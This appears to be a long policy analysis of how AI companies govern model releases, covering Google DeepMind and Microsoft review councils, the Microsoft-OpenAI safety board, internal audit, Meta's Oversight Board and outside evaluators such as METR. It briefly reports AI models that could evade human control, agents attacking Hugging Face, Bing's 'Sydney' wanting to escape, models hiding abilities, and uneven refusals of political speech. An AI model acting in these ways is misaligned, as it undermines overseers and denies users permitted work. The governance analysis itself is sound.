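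If a model reaches one of these levels, staff prepare a safety case, an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google may then release the model only if "the appropriate governance function" agrees. High-risk uses inside the company need the same approval if a model could greatly speed up AI research or might be able to evade human control. Google DeepMind (2025) had announced in September 2025 that it was extending safety case reviews to some large internal deployments. Reviewing internal use is a strength because a model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

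But Google does not say what the appropriate governance function is. The framework's governance section is one short paragraph in which Google promises clearly allocated responsibilities and a way to escalate problems. Outsiders knew more about who decides a year earlier, because the February 2025 version gave the AGI Safety Council, the RSC and Google's Trust & Compliance Council as examples of bodies that would approve Google's response when a model came close to a critical level.

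*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post by a team member at the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes a similar complaint. It praises most of the new version but says the framework doesn't make clear who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. These questions matter most for an internal board. If the RSC opposed a release that the head of a product group wanted, the public rules would not settle whose decision stood.

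The gap also weakens a possible legal safeguard. Google could probably face penalties for breaking its own framework under the California law that applies to OpenAI's. Releasing a dangerous model with no approval at all would clearly break Google's framework. But as long as only Google knows whose approval counts, it could satisfy the rule by having almost any senior employee sign off.

The approvers' test also leaves room for pressure. In judging the risk of misuse, they may consider whether a competitor's public model has the same abilities and weaker safeguards. If it does, Google's release may often add little danger. But this gives impatient managers a good argument for release whenever another company has been careless, and a committee of their subordinates may find it hard to resist.

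### Microsoft's layers of review

Microsoft's oldest internal board, Aether, advises senior management on AI, but management can reject its advice. When Schuett and colleagues compared ethics boards, Aether had about 20 members and regularly invited engineers into its working groups. The best-known claim about its influence is from Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher who helped to set it up, who said in 2018 that the company had cut off significant sales because of its recommendations. If he was right, Aether has cost Microsoft money, which is better evidence of influence than a set of principles. But Horvitz was describing his own committee, and outsiders cannot easily check what the sales were worth.

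Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, a permanent office with its own staff, does more of the daily work. It mainly writes rules and makes sure product teams follow them. Semafor reports that in 2022 the office published a 27-page document explaining how to apply Microsoft's AI principles to its products.

The office also reviews what Microsoft calls sensitive uses. Employees must report a planned use of AI if it could affect someone's legal position or access to things such as jobs and credit, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The office then advises the team or sets conditions. This reporting rule is a good answer to the problem that broke up Axon's board, because it determines which cases reach the reviewers. But it still depends on product teams to recognise and report sensitive uses, perhaps when they are already behind schedule.

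Hard questions can go to Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, which is made up of leaders from research, engineering and policy. When Microsoft (2023) described its safety policies for a British government summit, the council's co-chairs were Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. Like Ibrahim at Google DeepMind, Scott was reviewing work that he also had to deliver. Each product group also had employees responsible for applying the rules, and a team of testers independent of the product groups tried to make high-risk products misbehave.

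Microsoft's directors are further removed from decisions about individual models. The board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee has been responsible for overseeing the company's responsible AI policies and programmes, whereas a committee of OpenAI's directors can halt a particular model.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, is clearer than Google's about who decides whether to deploy a model. It covers models that could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or that could act autonomously in dangerous ways. Staff test each model, describe its safeguards and recommend whether to deploy it. The executives in charge of AI governance, or people they choose, make the final decision, so outsiders know whom to hold responsible.

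### The board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI

For years, Microsoft's most advanced products ran on OpenAI's models, so neither company could judge their risks alone. In 2021, the two companies set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in further products. Their staff then prepared files on the model's risks, including results from adversarial testing and sometimes from third-party evaluations. Microsoft says the board reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4, and that Microsoft then separately reviewed each product built on a model.

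A joint board has one clear advantage over a committee within a single company, which is that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI could fire the other's reviewers for objecting to its products. But both companies stood to gain from a quick release. Microsoft did not name the board's members in its account or explain what would happen if the two sides disagreed.

#### The Bing test in India

In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until that April, claimed in a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald that Microsoft had bypassed the board. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely,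 and did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling it out more widely.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this, saying the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it. OpenAI's spokesperson said in general terms that the company was proud of its safety record.

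Kokotajlo's account is second-hand on the most important point, the missing approval, but the strange behaviour was real. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seem to have encountered it months before the chatbot became famous, and that one of them complained about it in November 2022.

Microsoft's denial is not conclusive either. In 2023, it told Semafor that the tests in India used "earlier models", which leaves open whose models they were. Shaw's mention of a predecessor is also a little hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that the joint board's processes dated from 2021 and had covered GPT-4. Perhaps the companies reorganised or renamed the board in between.

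Even if Shaw was right about everything, the review failed to prevent an embarrassing launch. In February 2023, the new Bing told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses if it used the early model in Bing, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. So the people who knew the model best seem to have foreseen the problem, but the launch went ahead.

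Microsoft's reviewers tested the chatbot in several rounds before the limited preview, and the company released it in stages so that it could fix problems before more people used it. Microsoft also limited the length of conversations, because the chatbot's answers could drift in long ones. Fixing problems as they appeared was sensible for a chatbot that was strange but mostly harmless, but a staged release would be a poor way to discover that a model can help people build weapons.

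The dispute over India also matters for how companies write their rules, because a trial in one country may look too small to need approval even though real people use the product. Google's framework has a similar weakness. Google may skip its full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the unnamed governance function accepts the risk. This exception is reasonable for a dozen testers, but somebody has to decide when a test has become a launch.

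It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still exists. Microsoft described it as active in October 2023 and expected its process to evolve. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has since gained the right to halt a release, so OpenAI may need the joint board less. But Microsoft's employees have no say over OpenAI's models through that committee, and the committee isn't required to assess what Microsoft builds with them.

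The table lists the internal and joint bodies at the two companies.

| Body | Who sits on it | Who can overrule it | Known effect on a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional Review Committee | Rotating experts from DeepMind's staff | Not public | Endorsed the AlphaFold releases after outside advice |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chaired by Google DeepMind's chief operating officer and its vice president for responsibility | Not public | None public |
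| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg | Not public | None public |
| Aether | About 20 members in 2023 | Microsoft's senior management | Lost sales, according to Horvitz |
| Office of Responsible AI | Permanent staff | Microsoft's senior management | Sets conditions on sensitive uses |
| Responsible AI Council | Senior leaders, co-chaired in 2023 by Smith and Scott | Presumably the chief executive | None public |
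| Deployment Safety Board | Joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI | Not public | Reviewed GPT-4; no public refusal |

### Internal auditors who report to the directors

Some researchers want AI companies to add a separate group of employees to check whether the reviewers are doing their job. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, borrows the idea from the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model. Applied to an AI company, the first line is the teams that build and release models. The second is specialists who help them manage risk, such as Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the other two are effective and reports directly to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee.

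Auditors are employees, so they keep the better access that an internal board has, but senior management is not supposed to control what they investigate or report. In a dispute like the one over India, an auditor could check which model Microsoft had used, whether the rules required a review and whether anyone had approved the test, without having to judge whether GPT-4 was safe. They would then tell the directors, who could act on it.

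Directors need this help because many of them work part-time and learn about the company mainly from its managers. Helen Toner, who learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter while she was an OpenAI director, could have used this help. Schuett adds that auditors, like an ethics board, could receive reports from whistleblowers.

If a company already has good internal auditors, Schuett and colleagues expect an ethics board to add little by reviewing how the company manages risk. If it has none, a board could add a lot, but its members would probably lack the time and specialised knowledge to do the reviews well. This reasoning supports using full-time auditors for the work rather than a board that meets every few months.

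Schuett acknowledges that audits slow people down, that senior managers can win the auditors over, and that the scheme depends on people who can spot a bad practice. The last problem may be the hardest of these to solve in AI, because many auditors can check whether a form has a signature, but very few can tell whether a test would have caught a model that was hiding its abilities.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that auditors have to look beyond tests of individual models, and that the quality of their work depends on how much technical information they get. A company can employ its own auditors or hire a firm, which may be more independent but lets more people see the company's secrets. It also has to choose how often to audit. In an industry that releases several models a year, an annual audit could be out of date by the time it reaches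 the directors, while constant audits would disrupt work. The paper argues that an internal audit function would help companies meet their duty to assess systemic risks under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Of the five developers, Microsoft shows the clearest sign of adoption. Its Frontier Governance Framework states that it is subject to independent internal audit and board oversight. This deserves "adopted in part", because the framework does not explain how often the auditors look at AI safety or whether they have the expertise to judge it.

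Google has something close to an internal audit. At least once a year, it assesses whether it has followed its Frontier Safety Framework, and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the result. But Google does not say who carries out the assessment. If the safety teams assess themselves, or if the result goes only to the executives who approved the releases, the process is a useful management practice but not an internal audit.

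OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises management on whether a model is safe enough, so it belongs to the second line rather than internal audit. The evaluators Anthropic has promised to embed will come from outside the company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could still have internal auditors who examine AI safety, since companies rarely announce what their auditors work on. OpenAI and Anthropic at least have committees of directors who could make good use of such auditors.

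## Meta's Oversight Board and why it does not cover Meta's AI models

Meta has given outsiders more formal power than Google DeepMind or Microsoft has, but only over content. Its Oversight Board can order the company to remove or restore a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads, and Meta has promised to obey. No other body at the five developers comes as close to the external, binding board that Schuett and colleagues describe. Yet the Board has no authority over the AI models that Meta releases, even when it is ruling on a video that one of them generated.

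### A trust, a company and twenty members

Meta placed a trust and a limited liability company (LLC) between itself and the Board. In October 2019 it signed an agreement with a group of trustees that created the trust, and the trust set up the LLC. According to the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), the LLC employs the staff, signs a contract with each member and pays the members. Meta therefore has no employment contract with a member that it could end over a ruling. Meta funds the trust and cannot take the money back.

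Meta chooses the trustees, who consist of three to six individuals and a corporate trustee that handles administration. The six people listed on the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* page include Kate O'Regan, a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court, and Robert Post, a former dean of Yale Law School. Their chair, the lawyer Stephen Neal, is also a director of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run many AI models. This connection would be awkward if the Board ever reviewed AI models, although the trustees don't decide cases.

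The individual trustees also manage the LLC and, as its managers, appoint the Board's members. Meta therefore chooses the people who appoint the Board that judges it. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, elect their own successors.

Meta and the Board's first co-chairs recruited the original members together. Since then, a committee of members has looked for candidates, the whole Board has voted on each one, and the trustees have had 30 days to appoint or reject those who win the vote. Members serve three-year terms, for up to nine years, and the trustees automatically renew anyone who wants to stay and has fulfilled their contract. There were 20 members in July 2026. Meta says its employees, their spouses and its former employees cannot join.

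Of the five developers, Meta has the clearest rule on removing board members. Members can lose their seats early only for breaking the code of conduct, and the bylaws explicitly rule out removal over a content decision. Schuett and colleagues recommended this protection more firmly than any other.

One weakness in the Oversight Board's design is that the managers of the LLC can remove a member without a vote of the Board. When the Board itself wants to remove a member, two-thirds of the other members must agree. The managers need the consent of the individual trustees, but this adds little because the managers and the trustees are the same people.

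### From an appeal to a ruling

If a user reports a video and Meta leaves it up, the user must exhaust Meta's own appeals before taking the case to the Board. If the video is eligible, Meta then sends a reference number, and the user has 15 days to submit the case.

A committee of Board members has up to 90 days to decide whether to hear an appeal. Almost every appeal ends at this stage. The Board receives millions of requests and published a little over 200 decisions in roughly its first five years, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*.

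If the committee takes the case, staff assign it to five members, usually at random, with at least one from the region that the video mainly affects. The panel reads the user's statement and Meta's reasons and can consult outside experts. Panel members may not abstain. The whole Board then reviews the draft ruling and can, by majority vote, send the case to a new panel. The Board aims to publish its ruling within 90 days of announcing the case, and Meta has seven days to carry it out.

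These limits add up to about six months, not counting Meta's own appeals. A faster route takes at most 30 days and skips the review by the whole Board. Meta can ask for it when it refers a case, and the co-chairs decide whether to agree. But the co-chairs need Meta's consent to speed up a case that came from a user, which is odd because the Board can call its own emergency meetings, as Schuett and colleagues advise.

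### Rulings that bind and advice that doesn't

A decision usually includes a ruling on the post and recommendations about Meta's rules. Meta must follow the ruling unless doing so would break the law. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context and treat them the same way if it has the technical means. Meta must respond publicly to the recommendations within 60 days, but it can reject them. The same applies to policy advisory opinions, in which the Board gives its view on a general question at Meta's request.

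Meta has not always followed the Board's recommendations. In 2025, the Board asked it to remove the word "transgenderism" from its hate speech rules. Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'* reports that Meta was still "assessing feasibility" and did not commit to the three other recommendations in the case, including one to identify how its recent policy changes might harm LGBTQIA+ people.

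Over its lifetime, the Board has done better than this. *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024), a web page the Board has since updated, lists a total of more than 250 recommendations and reports that Meta has implemented or is working on 60% of them. Engadget quotes a higher figure from the Board, 75%, for recommendations that led Meta to agree to at least some changes. Both figures may be right, because a company can agree to part of a recommendation and never finish the work. Both come from the Board, which has an interest in looking effective, and neither gives a major reform more weight than a change of wording.

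The percentages also leave out decisions that Meta never brought to the Board. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end fact-checking in the United States and loosen its hate speech rules. Engadget reports that Meta did not consult the Board. Axon's ethics board broke up over much the same problem. The Oversight Board's bylaws let Meta ask for advice on a new policy but don't require it to.

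Some scholars doubt that even the rulings bind Meta. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, argues that the rulings "technically bind no one" and that the Board exists at the whim of its creator. No law forced Meta to create the Board, and the bylaws set no penalty for ignoring a ruling. California's attorney general, by contrast, can take OpenAI to court over its agreement on safety. Still, Meta made a public commitment with precise deadlines and does not seem to have openly defied a ruling. The commitment has held for decisions with little at stake for the company, since one post is rarely worth a public fight. It is much less certain that Meta would obey an order to withdraw a product it had spent billions on.

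The table grades the Board on content decisions, the only kind it makes.

| Recommendation | What the Board has | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Make the board a separate legal entity | A trust and an LLC that contracts with members | Adopted |
| Make decisions binding and state when the company may override them | Rulings on posts bind Meta unless they would break the law | Adopted |
| Let a formation committee choose the first members | Meta and the first co-chairs recruited them together | Adopted |
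| Let the board choose later members | Members vote on candidates; the trustees confirm or reject them | Adopted |
| Remove members only for cause and by a special majority | Only for breaking the code of conduct, but the trustees can act without a vote of the Board | Adopted in part |
| Let the board call urgent meetings | The lead co-chair or a majority of members can call one | Adopted |
| Publish the selection criteria and the board's role | Public charter, bylaws and code of conduct | Adopted |

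### Rulings on AI-generated content

The Board does deal with AI, because people post a lot of AI-generated material on Meta's platforms. Its advice has changed how Meta labels this material. The Board criticised Meta's policy on manipulated media, and in 2024 Meta agreed to change its labels, as MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* notes.

The Board's first major AI ruling of 2026 concerned an AI-generated video posted by a Facebook page during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. The video falsely showed widespread destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa, and Meta left it up without a prominent warning. On 10 March 2026 the Board overturned Meta's decision. It said the company should have attached a "High Risk AI" label, according to The Indian Express' *AI deepfakes during war*. The ruling may help in future wars, but it came almost nine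 months after this one ended, too late for the people the video had fooled.

The Board's other recommendations included a separate set of rules for AI-generated content, better detection tools, and a published list of penalties for users who fail to disclose that they used AI. It also asked Meta to put invisible watermarks on the output of its own AI tools, and criticized the company for inconsistently applying a shared technical standard for recording where a file came from, even to content from those tools. This is probably the closest the Board has come to addressing the design of Meta's AI products, and it could only make recommendations. Meta had not formally replied when Engadget reported on the Board that April.

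In June, the Board suggested ways to make it easier for ordinary people to report sexualised deepfakes (Moon, 2026, *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*). On 17 September, it published two more rulings on fake videos and called Meta's rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*, headline).

One of the September videos imitated a Scottish politician's face and voice to fake a statement about refugees. Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026), a Hungarian account of the rulings, gives Meta's reasons for leaving it up. No outside organisation that Meta trusts to flag content had flagged it, and Meta did not think it directly interfered with an election. Meta had not labelled it because the uploader had not disclosed that it was AI-generated. The Board decided that the video broke Meta's existing rules on hate speech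 and should also have carried a label. Meta said it would take the video down.

The other video showed a Muslim activist who had given a television interview about menstrual health education. Somebody altered the footage to ridicule her. Meta's systems automatically closed both the report about the video and the appeal, so perhaps no one at Meta ever looked at it. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and asked it to consider signs of AI manipulation when deciding which reports to handle first. Meta had until mid-November to respond to the recommendations.

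These cases show the difference between the Board's two powers. Meta agreed to remove the Scottish video as soon as the Board ruled. But the Board had already criticised the underlying weakness in March, which is that Meta's labels depend on uploaders admitting what they have done. The Scottish video may have appeared before that warning, so it doesn't prove that Meta ignored the advice. Still, the Board may have to keep correcting individual mistakes for as long as Meta keeps the policy that causes them.

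### One video and the model that made it

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Meta released Muse Video and Muse Image, the first video and image generation models from its Superintelligence Labs. Suppose somebody uses Muse Video to make a video in which a politician appears to insult refugees, and posts it on Facebook. If another user reports the video, Meta leaves it up, and that user appeals, the Board can take the case and order Meta to remove the video within a week.

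The Board cannot decide whether Meta should have released Muse Video. It also cannot order Meta to test the model on requests for fake videos of politicians, or to make the model refuse them. Nobody can appeal against a release, because an appeal has to start from a particular post. A change to the model could prevent someone from making fifty different videos of this kind, but removing one does little about the rest, because Meta's duty to look for copies covers only identical content.

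Meta let people use Muse Image, for example, to alter photos that others had posted publicly on Instagram, without asking their permission, and many users were furious. Someone who found an insulting version of their own photo on Instagram could eventually appeal to the Board about that picture, but Meta alone decided to offer the feature.

The Board's remit has other gaps that matter for AI. The bylaws exclude private messages and everything on WhatsApp and Messenger, so the Board could not review dangerous advice that Meta's chatbot gave someone in a WhatsApp conversation. Developers can also build Muse Spark, Meta's main language model, into their own products, and what it writes there never passes through Facebook or Instagram.

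Only Meta could extend this remit, by amending the part of the bylaws that contains the limits. It must first consult the Board and get the trustees' consent. Removing an existing power is harder, because two-thirds of the Board's members must agree. Giving the Board a vote on model releases would probably also require changing its charter, which ranks above the bylaws, because the Board's stated purpose concerns only content and content policies.

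Meta might be able to take a smaller step without an amendment by asking the board for a policy advisory opinion on, for example, which requests for videos of real people Muse Video should refuse. This would stretch the meaning of "content policy", and Meta could reject the advice, but outsiders would at least see the question and the answer. No public evidence shows that Meta has made such a request.

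### Who approves Meta's models

Meta reviews its own models. Its earlier safety framework, *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, divided this work into three stages: plan, evaluate and mitigate, and decide. In April 2026, Meta replaced it with a new version, which it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) and described as significantly more rigorous.

The new process begins before Meta has finished the model. Staff write down what they expect it to be able to do, what people will use it for and how Meta plans to deploy it, which can range from internal use to an open release. They also choose comparable models to measure it against. Staff then test the model and try to reduce the risks they find before Meta decides whether to go ahead.

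Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* describes a centralised review process that keeps "senior decision-makers" involved throughout. The earlier framework used the same phrase, which is about as informative as Google's "appropriate governance function" and less informative than the wording in Microsoft's framework. There is no public sign that anyone outside Meta has a vote.

Muse Spark was the first model to go through the new process. Meta says it tested the model extensively before deployment because Muse Spark can reason about areas of science that people could use for harm as well as good. The testing followed the new framework, which sets out the threats to test for and the thresholds for deployment. Meta published a Safety & Preparedness Report on the results.

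That is useful because outsiders can read what Meta tested and dispute its conclusions. But Meta published the framework on 8 April, the same day it released Muse Spark, so nobody outside the company could have used the new rules to object before the decision to release the model. By July, Muse Spark 1.1 was in public preview.

Meta's process for its AI models partly resembles the Board's, in that Meta writes a rule, someone applies it to a case, and the public gets an explanation. But users can appeal a decision about a post to the Board, whose members Meta does not employ, and there is no such appeal for decisions about models.

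### What the Board wants from AI companies

The Board has been trying to work on AI beyond Meta's platforms. In autumn 2025 it began talks with Meta about advising companies that make generative AI, Engadget reports. Paolo Carozza, a Board co-chair, said in December that the Board had also held "really preliminary" discussions with AI companies he did not name. An unnamed source told Engadget that some of them had privately said they were open to the idea. None had publicly shown interest by July 2026.

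The plan needs Meta's approval because the Board would have to change its governing documents. As of April, Meta had not said whether it would agree. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* by Tolomia (2026) still described the question as open in late May.

When Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a long statement of how the model should behave, the Board published an analysis by one of its members, Suzanne Nossel. She argued that Claude also needed the kind of oversight the Board provides for Meta, but denied that she was pitching the Board's services to Anthropic directly. Her basic point is reasonable, since a company that writes its model's rules, interprets them and judges its own compliance has the same problem Meta had with its content rules. But as Engadget also points out, the Board's members naturally want their institution to matter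 more.

#### The study of political speech

In July 2026 the Oversight Board tried to show what it could offer with *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), which tested ten large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), including models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The researchers asked for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. They compared the results for countries where the law permits such criticism with those for countries that restrict it, using ratings from Freedom House, which measures political freedom.

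On average, the models refused 14% of the requests about permissive countries and 34% of those about restrictive ones. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, declined to make a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing Thai law against insulting the monarchy. Some models' refusals to write a flyer against Xi Jinping cited a supposed general policy against criticising named leaders, but the same models then wrote that kind of flyer about Donald Trump.

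The Board also prompted the models for opinions. Refusal rates were about the same for both groups of countries, but the responses that did give an opinion were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries. This finding is less worrying than the first because the responses often cited the danger to the protester, and a warning about that danger is sensible advice for someone who lives under a repressive government.

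The Board used a small number of prompts and could not tell whether the refusals came from the training data, from attempts to make the models safer or from deliberate restrictions. It also warned that a model's explanation of its own refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause. Still, a gap of 20 percentage points is large, and few users would notice it, because hardly anyone asks for the same flyer about two governments. In its report, the Board asked AI companies to disclose government requests that affect their models, and to tell users when a law or political pressure has shaped an answer.

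The Board tested Meta's Llama as one of the ten models, but it used ordinary commercial access through Google and Microsoft, so any university could have done the same study. Meta had no role in the research, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, and none of the companies has to respond to it. If the Board had found the same pattern in Meta's moderation of posts, it could have ordered Meta to restore the posts it reviewed, and Meta would have had 60 days to respond to its recommendations.

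#### Other projects

The Board has since started more work of this kind. Its *Governing Chatbots for 13–17 year olds* project will produce guidance on chatbots for teenagers. In October, the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced a study of how companies should use language models to moderate content. For that study, the Board can use its early, confidential access to the system Meta is introducing.

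Nearly all of this advice is addressed to the industry as a whole. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don’t Want* goes furthest, calling for independent experts to assess and oversee AI models continuously. But the Board does not seem to have publicly asked Meta for a vote on whether to release Muse Spark or any other model. Meta's hesitation over letting the Board work with competitors is therefore a separate issue from the Board's lack of power over Meta's own models, and may have a different explanation.

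### Why Meta has not extended the Board to its models

Meta does not seem to have publicly explained why the Oversight Board does not cover its AI models. It has explained only why it created the Board. Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* quotes Zuckerberg as saying that Facebook should not make "so many important decisions about free expression and safety" on its own. The same argument applies rather well to a model that answers questions and makes pictures for a huge number of people.

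Meta came closest to stating an official position in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023), where it said it would consult the public about generative AI through what it called Community Forums. The same post mentioned the Oversight Board as a check on Meta's content decisions. So Meta was already considering outside input on AI while it had a body with binding powers, and it chose consultation for AI without explaining why. When Engadget asked about the Board's future in 2026, a spokesperson said only that Meta had committed to funding it through 2028 and that "nothing has changed".

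Any further explanation is inference, and the most obvious one is timing. The Board hears appeals after publication, which is tolerable for a post because Meta can take it down. But Meta's framework allows for open releases, and a company can't take back a model once people have downloaded it. Even for a model that stays on Meta's servers, the Board's standard process would take too long. About three months passed between Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1, roughly half the time the Board may take to decide a case about a single video. This is a reason to change the procedures rather than to reject outside review. The Board already has a 30-day track, and OpenAI's safety committee reviews models before their release.

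The Board judges posts against Meta's published content policies, with help from international human rights law. For years Meta had published no comparable rules on when a model was too dangerous to release, which is another possible explanation for why the Board does not cover its models. That explanation has become weaker since Meta published its frameworks, because an outside board could check whether Meta had run the tests it promised and stayed within its own thresholds. Schuett and colleagues suggest that ethics boards do a similar job, interpreting a company's principles in particular cases, and think this works better if the principles are public and the interpretation is binding.

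A more serious obstacle is that the Board's members are mostly experts in free speech and human rights. They would be good judges of whether a model should refuse to criticise the King of Thailand, but they are not the right people to decide whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Meta would have to appoint different members or create a second board. Neither would be especially hard, since the existing trust and LLC could also sign contracts with biologists or security researchers.

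Engadget's reporting raises concerns about secrecy and competition, but attributes them to an unnamed person familiar with the Board, not to Meta. Members have spent years hearing confidential details of how Meta moderates content, and Meta might not want them to advise its competitors. That is a good reason to hesitate before sharing the Board with OpenAI or Google, but a poor reason to keep the Board away from Muse, because a board that worked only for Meta would not be advising competitors. Meta has also given the Board confidential access to its new moderation system, which suggests that it can trust the Board with sensitive technology when it wants advice.

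Perhaps Meta has less use for the Board than it once did. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta was sending the Board fewer cases and policy questions, and had talked of ending its support after 2028. One option was for the Board's trust to create a new entity that would do similar work for other platforms. Nick Clegg, the Board's most vocal champion at Meta, left the company in 2025. Still, in May 2026, Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that Meta would keep referring difficult cases to the Board and asking for its advice. But if Meta is unsure whether it wants outsiders ruling on its posts, it is unlikely to invite them to rule on its AI models, which are its most expensive products. Meta also declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is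 consistent with a reluctance to accept outside oversight.

Meta readily amended the Board's governing documents when the trust wanted to fund a new body to settle disputes over content in Europe, so the legal work is probably not what stops Meta from extending the Board's scope to its AI models.

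## What overseers are allowed to see

Meta's Oversight Board can judge a fake video without knowing much about Meta, because the video is most of the evidence. Anyone overseeing an AI model needs test results, training records, accident reports and the opinions of the people who did the work, and nearly all of this is inside the company. Schuett and colleagues therefore want a board to compare several sources, so that it doesn't rely entirely on management.

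Overseers can get information from about five sources. Managers can brief them, and internal auditors can check whether the briefings are accurate. Employees can raise concerns. Outside evaluators can test the models and inspect the company's safety work. The overseers can also look at documents and systems themselves. Managers have the least control over what overseers see directly, but a part-time trustee with a login to Anthropic's servers would probably not know where to look, so the realistic alternative to management's account is usually someone else with the time and technical skill to investigate.

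Overseers have a right to information if a charter, contract or similar agreement promises it to them. Otherwise, management can stop providing it at any time.

| Company and body | Known sources | Right or courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Information it requests from the company; advance notice of some major decisions | A right, though the company may refuse some requests |
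| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Managers' briefings on safety tests; meetings of the company's directors; some staff concerns; one outside evaluator's full findings | A right for the meetings, which the chair may attend, and for the evaluator's findings; company procedure for staff concerns |
| Google DeepMind: its two safety councils | Members' own jobs inside the company | Company rules, which management can change |
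| Microsoft: Office of Responsible AI | Product teams' compulsory reports of sensitive uses | Company rules, which management can change |
| Meta: Oversight Board | Meta's reasons in each content case; statements from users; outside experts | Public rules for content cases; nothing comparable for AI models |

The Trust's right is broad on paper, but people can request only what they have some reason to think exists. As an OpenAI director, for example, Helen Toner could hardly have asked for ChatGPT's safety tests when she didn't know the product was about to launch. The SSC chair's right to sit in on the company's board meetings has a similar weakness, since the directors probably learn most of what they know from managers.

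Google DeepMind and Meta have also let outsiders examine their unreleased models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, studied both companies along with OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could publish. METR plans to repeat the exercise, but the companies seem to have given this access voluntarily.

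### METR's desks at Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with agreed access to its systems and staff. Anthropic had already shared internal material with METR for reviews of its risk reports. For one review, METR (2025) received unredacted internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. For a later one, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read a draft of the company's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. But METR still relied mostly on what Anthropic had written or chose to tell it.

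On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It said it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

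Anthropic still withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models from overseers. The first two exclusions are easy to defend, but withholding the architecture could matter for safety, because some architectures may make it harder to monitor a model's reasoning.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute these without revealing what it had to remove. Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

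- evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish
- those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge
- the top tier, which so far contains only METR, adds employee-like access

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

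The announced terms were more generous than those the companies first wanted. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they worried about their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

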